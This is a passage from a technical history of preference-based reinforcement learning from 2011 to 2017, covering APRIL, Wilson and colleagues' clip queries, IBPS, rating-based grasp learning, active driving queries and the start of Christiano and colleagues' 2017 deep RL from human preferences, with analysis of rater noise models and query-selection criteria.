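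For the shares, it uses the value $F$ that the SVM minimizes. When the weights satisfy every constraint in full, $F=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the margin is $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so a large $F$ means a small margin and presumably a small region. The program takes $1/F$ as a stand-in for the probability:

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\langle w^+,u\rangle}{F(w^+)}+\frac{\langle w^-,u^*\rangle}{F(w^-)}\right]$$

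Halving the margin quadruples $F$, which cuts the factor $1/F$ to a quarter. The two factors need not add up to 1 as probabilities would, so this is a rough substitute, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the guarantees of the original. The outer average is over runs $u$ of the candidate policy $\pi$, because the same policy can behave differently between runs. In the cancer task, the program averaged over 11 runs of each candidate.

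The method also assumes that some weight vector fits all the answers. Akrour and colleagues expect real experts to make mistakes, but argue that some vector will always fit a few dozen answers because there are so many more sensori-motor states. That is plausible, but a vector that fits a wrong answer may have little to do with what the expert wants. The sequel lists ignoring such errors among APRIL's shortcomings.

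### What fifteen comparisons bought

Akrour and colleagues first tested the criterion without a robot. They drew a random hidden weight vector and a fixed set of 1,000 points to represent runs. A program compared each point the criterion selected with the best one so far, always correctly, and the score was the hidden utility of the best point found. They repeated this 101 times for spaces of 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. The approximation did about as well as a direct estimate of the EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, but its advantage over picking points at random shrank as the number of dimensions increased. The 2011 histograms could have had several hundred entries, so tests up to 100 dimensions do not cover the range the method was built for.

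The two control tasks also used 101 runs each, with neural network policies of 37 and 397 weights. One was the mountain car task that Cheng and colleagues had used, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. A rule simulated the expert by selecting the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it within 1,000 steps, the run that came closest to the top at any point.

The other task was the simulated cancer treatment, now with any dose between 0 and 1, twelve months instead of six, and random noise in how the patient responds. Under the rule, the better run was the one with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Adding the two numbers counts a unit of one as equal to a unit of the other, whereas Cheng and colleagues had refused to trade them off. As stated, the rule also leaves out deaths, although patients in the simulation can die. The task is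 convenient for testing an algorithm, but with a fixed trade-off it no longer shows why preferences are needed.

The experiments mainly compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received one expert trajectory at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy in its second round on the cancer task and after 7 rounds on average on the mountain car task. APRIL matched it after about 15 comparisons on both tasks. CMA-ES, a standard search method that learns no utility, did not match it within the number of demonstrations tested.

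Inverse reinforcement learning probably learns the cancer task quickly because a good treatment keeps the patient mostly in the state with no tumour and no toxicity. The demonstration therefore gives that state the highest weight, and the learner heads for it. In the mountain car task, the run stops when the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears in the histogram, and the learner has to discover that time spent anywhere else is bad.

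Fifteen bits is very little information, far less than an expert trajectory contains. That supports the claim of Akrour and colleagues that limited outside information can be enough. It does not show that choosing the queries well made the difference, because on the two control tasks they ran neither their own 2011 method nor APRIL with randomly chosen queries. Only the artificial test isolates the effect of the criterion. The count again leaves out the robot's practice, which was multiplied by running each candidate policy 11 times.

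### Short clips from a shared start

Wilson and colleagues instead used a *trajectory preference query*, which asks the rater to compare two trajectories of $K$ steps that begin in the same state. $K$ is usually much smaller than the length of a full run, so this report calls these trajectories clips. They chose this format for the rater's convenience, describing pairs of short demonstrations as "an intuitive and manageable object for experts to assess." They contrast it with the 2011 method, which uses histograms and therefore needs runs long enough to show how a policy divides its time.

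Short clips were therefore in use five years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made them standard. That paper states that its way of collecting feedback closely follows that of Wilson and colleagues (2012). The important change in 2017 was that the clips being compared no longer had to start from the same state.

Starting both clips from the same state avoids a problem that Wirth and colleagues describe, that the rater may prefer a clip only because it began in a better position. But it requires a simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state, and someone has to choose the states. Wilson and colleagues assume they are given a distribution of start states that are reachable and worth asking about. Comparing whole runs requires no such distribution, but Akrour and colleagues suspected that experts make more errors of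 judgment when they must watch each run to the end.

Both groups used the mountain car, which shows that a short clip takes less time to watch but requires the rater to know more about the solution. In APRIL's version, the rater sees up to 1,000 steps and can tell whether the car got out. In a clip of ten steps, the car almost never gets out, and the right move is often to drive away from the goal to gather speed on the opposite slope. A rater who knows this will prefer the clip in which the car backs up, but one who doesn't may well prefer the clip in which it struggles towards the top. Wilson and colleagues' rater had the necessary knowledge because they gave it a good policy for every task.

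### A hidden policy in place of a hidden reward

Wilson and colleagues suppose that the rater has a *target policy* in mind, with unknown parameters $\theta^*$, and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done. The learner tries to find $\theta^*$ without using a reward model.

Likeness needs a measure. The distance between two clips is the sum, over the steps, of how far apart their states and actions are:

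$$f(\xi,\xi')=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl(\lVert s_t-s'_t\rVert+\lVert a_t-a'_t\rVert\bigr)$$

The target policy may act randomly, so the distance from a clip to the policy is an average, $d(\xi,\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}[f(\xi,\xi^*)]$, over clips $\xi^*$ that the policy produces from the same start. The rater's answer then follows a probit model:

$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta^*)-d(\xi_i,\theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

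This is the formula from the background section with distances in place of returns. The noise $\sigma_r$ now applies to the difference as a whole, so the factor $\sqrt2$ disappears. With $\sigma_r=1$, the value used in the experiments, a rater comparing clips at distances of 2 and 3 picks the closer one with probability 0.84, but at distances of 2 and 2.1 the probability is only 0.54.

The distance used by this kind of rater compares the clips moment by moment, so a car that does exactly what the target policy does, but a little later, counts as different at every step. A car that does better than the target also counts as different, just like one that does worse. The distance also adds position and speed as if they had the same unit. Wirth and colleagues object that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and that the plain Euclidean distance used here is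 hard to apply when states have many continuous dimensions. Designing the distance therefore brings back some of the work of designing a reward.

Before any answers, the learner assumes that each parameter of the target policy follows a normal distribution around zero with variance 2. Bayes' rule combines this prior, $P(\theta)$, with the probit model. Taking $\xi_i$ as the preferred clip in each pair, the posterior distribution after a set of answers $D$ is

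$$P(\theta\mid D)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{(\xi_i,\xi_j)\in D}\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta)-d(\xi_i,\theta)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

A policy is probable if it would have produced clips closer to the preferred ones than to the rejected ones.

No formula gives this distribution directly, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with *Hybrid Monte Carlo*. The method treats a policy's parameters like the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, uses the surface's slope to trace its path, and accepts or rejects the endpoint with a probabilistic test. Over many pushes, the ball's positions form a sample from the posterior. Using the slope helps because random steps that ignore it would mostly land on improbable policies in a space of up to 100 parameters.

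The slope depends on how the distance $d$ changes with the policy, and the learner can estimate this from simulated runs:

$$\frac{\partial d(\xi,\theta)}{\partial\theta_m}=\mathbb{E}\left[f(\xi,\xi^*)\sum_{k}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_m}\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_k$ in state $s_k$. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the slope, so the learner needs only a simulator, not explicit equations for the physics. But whenever it recomputes the slope, it has to simulate new clips for each answered query, which Akrour and colleagues identify as a drawback of sampling policies directly.

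At the end, the learner returns the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability. It has no separate reinforcement learning stage because it uses the answers to choose the policy directly.

### Disagreement and belief change

Both strategies for choosing a query start from this sample. In *query by disagreement*, the program draws a start state and two policies from the posterior. It simulates both policies from that state and computes the average distance $g$ between their clips. If $g$ is above a threshold, it shows the rater one clip from each policy. Otherwise, it draws a new state and two new policies and tries again. If no pair passes after a set number of attempts, it uses the pair with the largest $g$.

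The threshold is the distance $t$ at which $\Phi(t/\sigma_r)=0.95$, or $1.64$ when $\sigma_r=1$. If one of the two policies were the target and always acted the same way, the rater would recognize its clip at least 95% of the time. The threshold also suits human raters, who find near-identical clips hard to compare and make more mistakes on them.

The weakness of the strategy is that it consults only two policies. Their clips may differ greatly while every other plausible policy agrees about which is better, and then the answer teaches the learner little. *Expected belief change* looks at the whole sample. It generates a set of candidate queries and asks of each how far the answer would shift the posterior, measured by

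$$V=\int\bigl|P(\theta\mid D)-P(\theta\mid D,y)\bigr|\,d\theta=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\left|1-\frac{P(y\mid\theta)}{P(y\mid D)}\right|$$

where $y$ is the answer. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each policy by exactly that ratio. The program can't know the answer in advance, so it computes $V$ for both answers and weights them by how probable it thinks they are.

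Choosing the query with the least predictable answer would treat the following two cases alike, but $V$ distinguishes them. In the first, half of the sampled policies give the answer "A is better" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. The overall probability is 0.5, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, and $V$ is 0.9 whichever answer the rater gives. In the second, every sampled policy gives the answer a probability of 0.5. The overall probability is still 0.5, but all the ratios are 1 and $V$ is zero, because the uncertainty comes from the rater's noise and neither answer would separate one policy from another.

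Expected belief change counts any shift in the probabilities of the policies, even one that hardly affects performance, whereas APRIL's criterion, the EUS, counts only what leads to a better run. Viappiani and Boutilier favour criteria like the EUS for this reason, and report that these criteria often produce better queries than strategies that only reduce uncertainty. Nobody compared the two on the same robot task in 2012. Deep reinforcement learning at first used a simpler criterion than either. Christiano and colleagues selected queries by the disagreement among several reward models, and left the value of information to future work.

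### Fifty queries against five hundred

Wilson and colleagues tested both strategies on four standard control problems: mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a bicycle upright, and acrobot, in which a two-link robot must swing itself up into a handstand by applying torque at its "hips". They withheld the task reward from the learner and used it only to score the policies the learner returned. As a baseline, they drew each query's start state from the same distribution but its two policies from the prior, without using earlier answers.

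| Task | Policy parameters | Steps per clip | Gain over random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | slight |
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | large |
| Cart and pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | large |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | slight |

Wilson and colleagues say in their text that the cart-and-pole clips were 10 steps long and that they averaged over 20 runs, but in the caption to their results they give 20 steps and 50 runs.

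The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries. In the mountain car task, however, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Many different parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour in this task and in the cart and pole task, so two policies drawn at random tended to give clips that were hard to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones.

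The other two tasks left little room for improvement. In acrobot, 25 random queries were enough to identify the target. With the bicycle, most positions lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, so Wilson and colleagues started every clip close to balance. From there, a bad policy is easy to recognize within 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, and good policies are not rare. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

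Some of the tenfold saving in the mountain car may come from proposing plausible policies rather than from picking the best pair among them. Both strategies draw their policies from the posterior, which the random baseline ignores. A baseline that drew two policies from the posterior and showed their clips without any further test would have separated the two effects.

The 50 queries also aren't directly comparable with APRIL's 15. Fifty pairs of ten-step clips come to 1,000 steps, the same as one full-length run in APRIL's version of the task, and fifteen such runs could take up to 15,000 steps to watch. The clips would therefore take much less time to watch, but their rater already knew how to drive the car out.

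### A rater that matches the learner's model

The answers in these four experiments came from a program that held a hand-designed, nearly optimal target policy. For each query, it used the learner's own distance measure to compare the two clips with that policy's behaviour, then drew its answer at random with probabilities that depended on those distances. The program answered from a hidden policy rather than from the task reward, as a scripted teacher usually does, and so matched the learner even more closely. Christiano and colleagues describe this feedback as drawn from the Bayesian model itself.

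This match between the rater and the learner's model of the rater makes learning easier. The model correctly assumes that the rater prefers clips closer to a target policy, so the learner only has to find that policy. The model also uses the rater's own measure of closeness and the right form for the errors, which are frequent when two clips are about equally close to the target and rare otherwise. Under these conditions Bayes' rule gives each answer the correct weight, and with enough varied queries the posterior concentrates on policies that behave like the target.

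A human rater would break these conditions, and even an occasional slip could have a large effect. If two clips differ by 3 in their distance from the target, the model with $\sigma_r=1$ puts the probability of a wrong answer at about 1 in 740. A person who sometimes looks away or presses the wrong key may err once in 50 queries, however different the clips are. When that happens, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of a policy that fits the wrong answer by about 740, and it takes an equally strong correct answer to reverse this. Query by disagreement makes such cases common because it selects pairs that differ clearly, and the model assigns those pairs the lowest probability of a wrong answer.

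A rater's errors of judgment would do more lasting harm than slips. A person who does not know that the mountain car must first back up to gain momentum might consistently prefer the clip that ends nearer the top. The learner would then conclude that the target policy drives straight at the hill, and further queries would make it more certain. Choosing queries well offers no protection, because the program predicts the effect of each answer from the same mistaken model of the rater. A misread answer can also move the learner furthest on the queries with the largest expected belief change.

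This objection applies to APRIL's tests too, but less strongly. In the artificial problem, the rater and the learner again shared a model, a weighted sum with no errors. In the two control tasks, the simulated raters judged by the closest approach to a hilltop or by a patient's state in the last month. Neither is a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, so APRIL's utility could only approximate the judgments it learned from. But the simulated raters applied these rules without error or fatigue, as APRIL assumes its expert will.

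A matched rater is a sensible first test. If the learner had failed with it, the cause would have been the sampling or the choice of queries, and Wilson and colleagues could rule that out. The number of queries needed may differ with other raters, because it depends on how much the learner gains from each answer, and a matched rater's answers are exactly as informative as they are in the model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not clear whether the method could work with real human feedback or extend to complex tasks.

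## First trials with people, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 Akrour and colleagues ran their method on a physical robot and judged its runs themselves. APRIL, their 2012 method, assumed a rater who never makes mistakes. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a companion report on the same trial, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag write that this assumption failed when they tried APRIL on a robot. They needed a learner that could keep learning despite a wrong answer from the rater.

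### A threshold for mistakes

The new method, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), keeps most of APRIL. The utility of a run is still a weighted sum $\langle w,u\rangle$ of its features $u$, and the rater still compares each new run with the best one so far. What IBPS adds is a model of mistakes with a single parameter, a threshold $\delta$. If $z=\langle w,u-u'\rangle$ is the amount by which the rater truly prefers run $u$ to run $u'$, then

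$$P(u\succ u'\mid w,\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & z\ge\delta\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\dfrac{z}{2\delta} & |z|<\delta\\[2pt] 0 & z\le-\delta\end{cases}$$

A rater with a threshold of 0.4 always picks the better of two runs if their utilities differ by 0.4 or more. If the utilities differ by 0.2, the rater picks the better run 75% of the time, and if they are equal, the rater guesses.

The learner does not know $\delta$. IBPS supposes that every answer has its own threshold, which may lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum $M$ with equal probability. Averaging over these thresholds gives

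$$P(u\succ u'\mid w)=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{|z|}\right)\qquad\text{for }0<|z|<M$$

With $M=0.5$, the chance of a correct answer is 0.76 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.92 for a difference of 0.25.

Akrour and colleagues considered one fixed threshold for the whole session but chose a new threshold for each answer, so that a mistake affects only the answer in which it occurs. Under a fixed threshold, a single large mistake would imply that the threshold is large, and the learner would have to discount all the other answers too. With separate thresholds, the learner may take longer to identify the utility of a consistent rater, but it can follow a rater whose wishes change during the session.

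If a weight vector implies that the rater chose a run worse than the other by $M$ or more, the vector's probability becomes zero, and no later answer can raise it. So $M$ has to be larger than the worst mistake the rater will make.

Mistakes also affect the choice of the next run, because APRIL's criterion, the expected utility of selection, assumes that the rater picks the better of two runs. Akrour and colleagues prove that mistakes lower this expected utility by at most $M/19.6$, so the program can still rank candidates as if the answers were always right. The loss is small because raters rarely misjudge large differences, and their frequent mistakes on small differences have little effect. The expected loss is largest, at $0.05M$, when the runs differ by about $0.28M$ and the rater errs 18% of the time.

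### Five answers and one mistake

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera of 52 by 39 pixels. Akrour and colleagues were interested in swarm robots that dock with each other to form a larger machine, but they simplified the task to one robot reaching another that stood still with its lights on. They divided the camera's view into 16 states, 15 for the combinations of five distances and three directions and one for "nothing in sight". The robot could stay where it was, move forward or backward, or turn left or right. A policy assigns one of these five actions to each state, so there are about 150 billion policies. The features of a run were the shares of time spent in each state, with earlier steps counting for more.

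After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the rater activated the robot's front sensors to signal "better" or its back sensors to signal "worse", then returned it to the starting position. The 2011 method required the robot to practise between demonstrations, but this one did not. Akrour and colleagues supplied the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the program used these to compute the best policy for any set of weights. To average over the plausible weights, it drew 50,000 random weight vectors and gave more influence to those that explained the rater's answers better. This replaced the two rough approximations in APRIL, and was practical partly because there were only 16 weights instead of hundreds.

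Akrour and colleagues ran the training five times, and in every run the robot reached its target after five answers from the rater. The task was easy, though, because the rater wanted the robot to spend its time in one particular state out of 16, and four yes-or-no answers can in principle identify one item among 16.

In one of the five runs, the rater's third answer wrongly favoured a demonstration in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The weight of "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, which misdirected the policy. The learner recovered after one more answer, probably because it acted on the mistake straight away. Anyone would reject a run in which the robot turns away from its target, and this rejection corrects the weights. The timing remains unclear, because Akrour and colleagues also attribute a drop in average performance at the sixth step to this mistake.

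The trial shows that the method can work despite a rater's mistake, but not how often people make mistakes. The raters were also unusually well prepared, since they had designed the states, the features and the learner. Even so, they sometimes found two runs equally bad. The companion report therefore describes another possible answer, "neither better nor worse", which the rater gave through the side sensors. The learner treats it as two opposite answers to the same question, so the best-fitting weight vectors give both runs the same utility.

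Akrour and colleagues also concluded that a rater has to make fine distinctions. A rater who considers everything short of the goal equally bad gives the robot no direction. The rater should also prefer a robot that stays at the target to one that only passes through it. In an earlier test in a simulated grid world, a rule had supplied the answers, favouring the run that reached the goal first regardless of how long the robot stayed there. After 60 answers, only 75% of the training runs had produced the target behaviour, and the robot was still exploring widely. Akrour and colleagues tentatively attributed the excessive exploration to the rule.

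### When the learner expects too many mistakes

Akrour and colleagues returned to a simulated rater to study the noise model. The robot had to reach a corner of a 25-square grid, and a program answered from a hidden utility, making mistakes according to the threshold model. They separately set the rater's true maximum threshold, $M_E$, and the maximum that the learner assumed, $M_A$. A larger maximum meant a less competent rater. They tried 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for both, but never let the learner assume a more competent rater than it had.

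The rater's true competence affected the speed of learning most. But with $M_E=1/4$, the same simulated rater made more mistakes when the learner assumed $M_A=1$ than when it assumed the correct value. The formula that produces the rater's answers does not include the learner's assumption, so the assumption can only have affected the number of mistakes by changing which questions the learner asked.

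Suppose the rater prefers one run by 0.15. Under the threshold formula, a learner with $M_A=1/4$ gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, so the answer shifts the odds by a factor of about 20 towards a weight vector that agrees with it over one that disagrees equally strongly. With $M_A=1$, the probability is 0.72 and the factor about 2.5. The second learner therefore takes longer to find good runs and keeps showing the rater poor ones, which are hard to tell apart. A rater with $M_E=1/4$ errs about 5% of the time when two runs differ by 0.15 but 24% of the time when they differ by 0.05, so more of the answers are wrong, and this slows the learner further.

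Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, report the same result and say that it holds whatever the rater's true competence. However, their error curves compare different values of $M_A$ only for the most competent rater. Their experiments also omit the opposite mistake, in which the learner overestimates its rater. Such a learner could permanently rule out the correct weights after one large error, so the results do not justify assuming a nearly perfect rater. The experiments do show that an error rate measured with one learner may not hold for another, because errors depend on the questions as well as the rater.

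### Programming by feedback

The 2014 paper presents preference learning as a way of programming in which the user only judges what the computer proposes and never writes instructions. Akrour and colleagues expected two difficult periods in a session. At the beginning, the proposals are so poor that the user may see no difference in quality between them. Near the end, they are all good, and small differences are easy to misjudge. In both periods the user gets little in return for the effort and may start to answer carelessly.

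They kept the threshold model to account for the user's limited competence, but distinguished competence from consistency. A user is competent if their preferences fit their goal, and consistent if those preferences fit each other. The computer can't tell the two apart. The threshold model allows for occasional mistakes on close calls, but not for a consistent misunderstanding, such as always preferring the mountain car that ends closer to the hilltop.

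Akrour and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Description of the state | Comparisons needed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 25 squares | about 30 | a program |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 continuous variables | 2 | a program |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | 4 continuous variables | 15 | a program |
| Moving a Nao robot to a target pose | 13 or 20 states | 10 or 24 | not stated |

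One target pose for the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, was a raised hand. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a user can teach the robot simple behaviours within minutes. They do not say who judged its movements, so the experiment shows that a physical robot can learn from preferences, but those preferences may not have come from a person.

The learner needed only two comparisons for the cart and pole, largely because of the features it was given. Akrour and colleagues described each run by nine numbers, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to the upright balance point, and the learner gave it the highest weight, so the two answers only had to direct the learner to a feature that already nearly described the goal. Before asking for any comparisons, the program had also used 33,000 recorded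 transitions to estimate how the cart and pole move.

Akrour and colleagues compared these results favourably with those of Wilson and colleagues, who needed about 15 queries for the cart and pole and about 20 for the bicycle. But a demonstration of the cart and pole lasted 3,000 steps, while Wilson and colleagues showed short clips. Akrour and colleagues attributed the 30 comparisons needed for the grid world to the features. These recorded the time spent in each square but not which squares were neighbours, so when the program learned that one square was good, it could not infer anything about the squares around it.

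### Corrections instead of verdicts

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain and colleagues (2013) let users either re-rank the movements that a robot arm proposed or improve one of them directly. The improved movement only has to be better than the original, not optimal, so each correction also provides a comparison between the two.

Akrour and colleagues describe this as a different division of labour. In their own method, the robot must find new behaviour to show, and it can get stuck if it never tries anything much better. In Jain and colleagues' method, the user does the exploring, and the robot works out what the improvements have in common. The user therefore needs more expertise, because improving a movement requires some idea of how it should go. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, add that the method needs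 a model that predicts the result of a movement. It therefore cannot be used directly for grasping, where the result depends on contacts between fingers and object that are hard to predict.

### Ratings of a robot's grasp

Daniel and colleagues asked people to rate runs with numbers instead of comparing them. They accept that people judge better in relative terms, but a comparison provides only one bit. They cite George Miller's 1956 review of psychological experiments, in which people could reliably convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus that varied in one respect. Numbers can also show that a preference is strong, which a choice between two runs can't.

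Since ratings are noisy, the learner fits them with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that predicts the rating of a new outcome from the ratings of similar outcomes, and also computes how uncertain the prediction is. If $R$ is the list of ratings so far, the predicted rating of an outcome $o$ and its variance are

$$\mu(o)=k^{\top}K^{-1}R,\qquad \sigma^2(o)=k(o,o)-k^{\top}K^{-1}k$$

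Here $k$ lists how similar $o$ is to each rated outcome. The matrix $K$ holds the similarities between rated outcomes, with the noise variance $\beta$ added along its diagonal. An outcome unlike any rated outcome has small entries in $k$, so its variance stays high.

The program uses this uncertainty to decide whether to request a rating. After each round of attempts, it finds the outcome most likely to improve on the best one so far. It requests a rating only if nobody has rated that outcome and $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeds a limit $\lambda$. On the real robot, $\lambda$ was 3. If repeated ratings of the same grasp typically vary by 50 points, the program requests a rating only when its uncertainty is above 150. For all other attempts, it learns from the predicted ratings.

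Daniel and colleagues trained a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a cardboard box weighted with metal bars. The robot had no camera image, so the reward model received only the forces at the fingertips. They ran three trials of 150 grasps each, in which the robot requested 6, 12 and 27 ratings on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. Earlier solutions stopped working, and the robot requested more ratings while it developed a different grasp. It learned to lift the box and keep it level in all three trials.

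The researchers also wrote a reward by hand, based on the total force of the fingers. With this reward, the robot learned to lift the box but tilted it. The learned reward transferred to a wooden pestle without new ratings, but the pestle was similar in size, and the forces of a good grasp may not have differed much.

Daniel and colleagues used a program to supply the ratings for most of their simulated experiments, and they checked it against a person. In a task where a simulated arm had to reach a point, a human expert rated attempts by setting a vertical bar on a screen, while the program gave the true reward plus random noise. Learning progressed similarly with both. This supports using simulated ratings for that task, where quality was the distance to a target, but the same noise might not imitate someone judging a grasp. They don't report how many people gave ratings in either experiment.

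Wirth and colleagues were not convinced that people can reliably convey the extra information in a rating. They cited experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons worked better, but called for more studies with human subjects before anyone decides how to combine the two.

### Composing a question from scratch

In all the methods so far, the rater judged something the learner had produced while trying to do the task. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead generated driving scenes specifically for people to compare. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to give it a numerical reward. Daniel and colleagues had assumed the opposite about numerical rewards.

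Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the method. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. A query consists of a starting situation, the movements of the other cars, and two sequences of actions for the car in question. An optimizer adjusts all of these to find the query with the highest *volume removal*:

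$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)]\bigr\}$$

Each expectation is the share of the probability over weight vectors that one of the two answers would remove. Judging a query by the smaller value ensures that it is useful whichever answer the person gives. Suppose four weight vectors are equally plausible. If two of them predict $A$ with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, either answer removes half of the total. If, for a second query, three predict $A$ with probability 0.9 and one with 0.1, the answer $A$ removes only 0.3, so the program chooses the first query.

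This criterion has a flaw when used with the exact Bradley–Terry formula. If $A$ and $B$ are identical, every weight vector gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so either answer again seems to remove half of the total, even though it teaches the learner nothing. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the probability with the approximation $\min(1,e^{d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. This equals 1 for identical trajectories, so using it in the criterion would correctly give a volume removal of zero.

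In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the correct reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not generate them from scratch. They then ran a study with people. In simulation, the experimenter can compute how closely the learned weights match the true ones. Nobody knows a person's true weights, so a study with people needs another test of success, such as whether they like the resulting driving.

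People also have to wait after every answer while the program solves the optimization problem and draws new weight samples. Bıyık and Sadigh consider this too slow for a live session, so they generated ten queries at a time. This shortens the session but requires more answers, because the program can't use the answers to earlier queries in a batch to choose later ones.

### What the features had already settled

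The experiments of 2011 and 2012 used only simulated raters. From then until the end of 2017, the human raters were mostly experts, in some cases the researchers themselves. Wirth and colleagues published their survey at the end of 2017 and listed use by non-experts as one of the field's aims.

The survey describes utilities that are linear in a set of features as the most common approach. Such a utility can represent only preferences about things the features capture. The docking robot could learn to prefer being close to its target because someone had divided its camera image by distance and direction. It could not have learned to approach slowly, since no feature recorded its speed. The work that researchers did beforehand therefore helped keep the number of answers in these trials small. In the Nao trials, going from 13 states to 20 raised the number of comparisons from 10 to 24, which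 suggests that this advantage shrinks quickly as the number of states grows, although the larger version also needed twice as many actions to reach the target.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed some of this preparation. Their learner needs no model of how the environment responds to actions. It also builds its own features in continuous tasks by placing bell-shaped functions around states it has visited, 300 for the acrobot, 400 for the bicycle and 700 for swinging up a pendulum. It then looks for weights between −1 and 1 that maximize

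$$\sum_k c(d_k),\qquad c(d)=\begin{cases}d & d>0\\ 2d & d\le 0\end{cases}$$

where $d_k$ is the utility of the preferred run minus that of the other in comparison $k$. A violated preference thus counts twice as much as a satisfied one. A standard solver found the weights in under 0.1 seconds, while a Bayesian alternative took between 80 and 150 seconds and was not consistently better.

The learner doesn't search for the most informative query either. It limits how far each new policy may depart from the last, to keep some randomness in the policy. It then collects ten runs and has the most promising ones compared with the best so far, usually with one comparison per round. In the grid world it did better than *Programming by Feedback*. On the acrobot, the median run reached the goal in about 211 steps after 15 rounds, against 385 for an earlier method. Wirth and colleagues concluded that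 elaborate exploration strategies might be unnecessary, whereas most methods since 2012 had focused on selecting queries.

All the preferences in this study came from the task reward or, for the acrobot, from the number of steps to the goal. They contained no deliberate errors, and Wirth and colleagues left noisy preferences to future work. The researchers also tuned several settings by hand on the preference-based tasks, including the limit on policy changes. A researcher can repeat an experiment with a scripted teacher as often as needed to find good settings, but each new attempt with a person requires another session of answers.

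## Short clips, neural reward models and hired raters, 2017

The learners of the previous six years needed few answers partly because somebody had already reduced each task to a short list of features. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead of using such a list trained neural networks to score Atari games from the screen images and simulated robots from their ordinary observations. They hired contractors who did not know the algorithm to do most of the judging. Their method needed far more answers, 700 for a robot and 5,500 for a game, whereas Akrour and colleagues had usually needed a few dozen at most.

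Christiano and colleagues used the same basic loop that Akrour and colleagues had used since 2012, and followed Wilson and colleagues in using short clips. Wilson's method started both clips in a query from the same chosen state, but in an Atari game, or for a robot with dozens of degrees of freedom, the agent could never reach most randomly chosen states. Christiano and colleagues therefore started each clip from whatever state the agent had reached, so the two clips in a query almost never started from the same state.

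### Three processes side by side

The program runs the usual loop as three simultaneous processes: training the policy, choosing clips for the rater and fitting the reward model. None waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while a rater decides.

The agent therefore trains on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots because both improve a policy in small steps and had worked with changing rewards before. They kept the settings that work for ordinary tasks, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy's choices random. They adjusted this bonus because TRPO could settle too early on behaviour that the first, poor reward model scored highly.

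They also spread the queries over the training run. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 of the Atari ones, showed an untrained agent moving at random. After that the rate of queries fell as training went on. For the robots it was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^{6}}{T+2\times10^{6}}$$

after $T$ time steps, so it had halved by step 2 million and dropped to a third by step 4 million. The early answers give the agent a usable reward to start from, and the later ones correct that reward for situations the agent has only just learned to reach. In Atari the reward model trained on the latest 3,000 answers only, so that old clips of clumsy play did not drown out the new ones.

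### From a verdict on a clip to a reward for each step

For the robots, the reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it was an image-recognition network that received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Both networks produced one number per time step, and the score $\hat R$ of a clip was the sum of these numbers. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task), and Atari clips lasted about 1.7 seconds (25 steps).

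The scores enter the Bradley–Terry model with one change. Christiano and colleagues assumed that in 10% of queries the rater answers at random:

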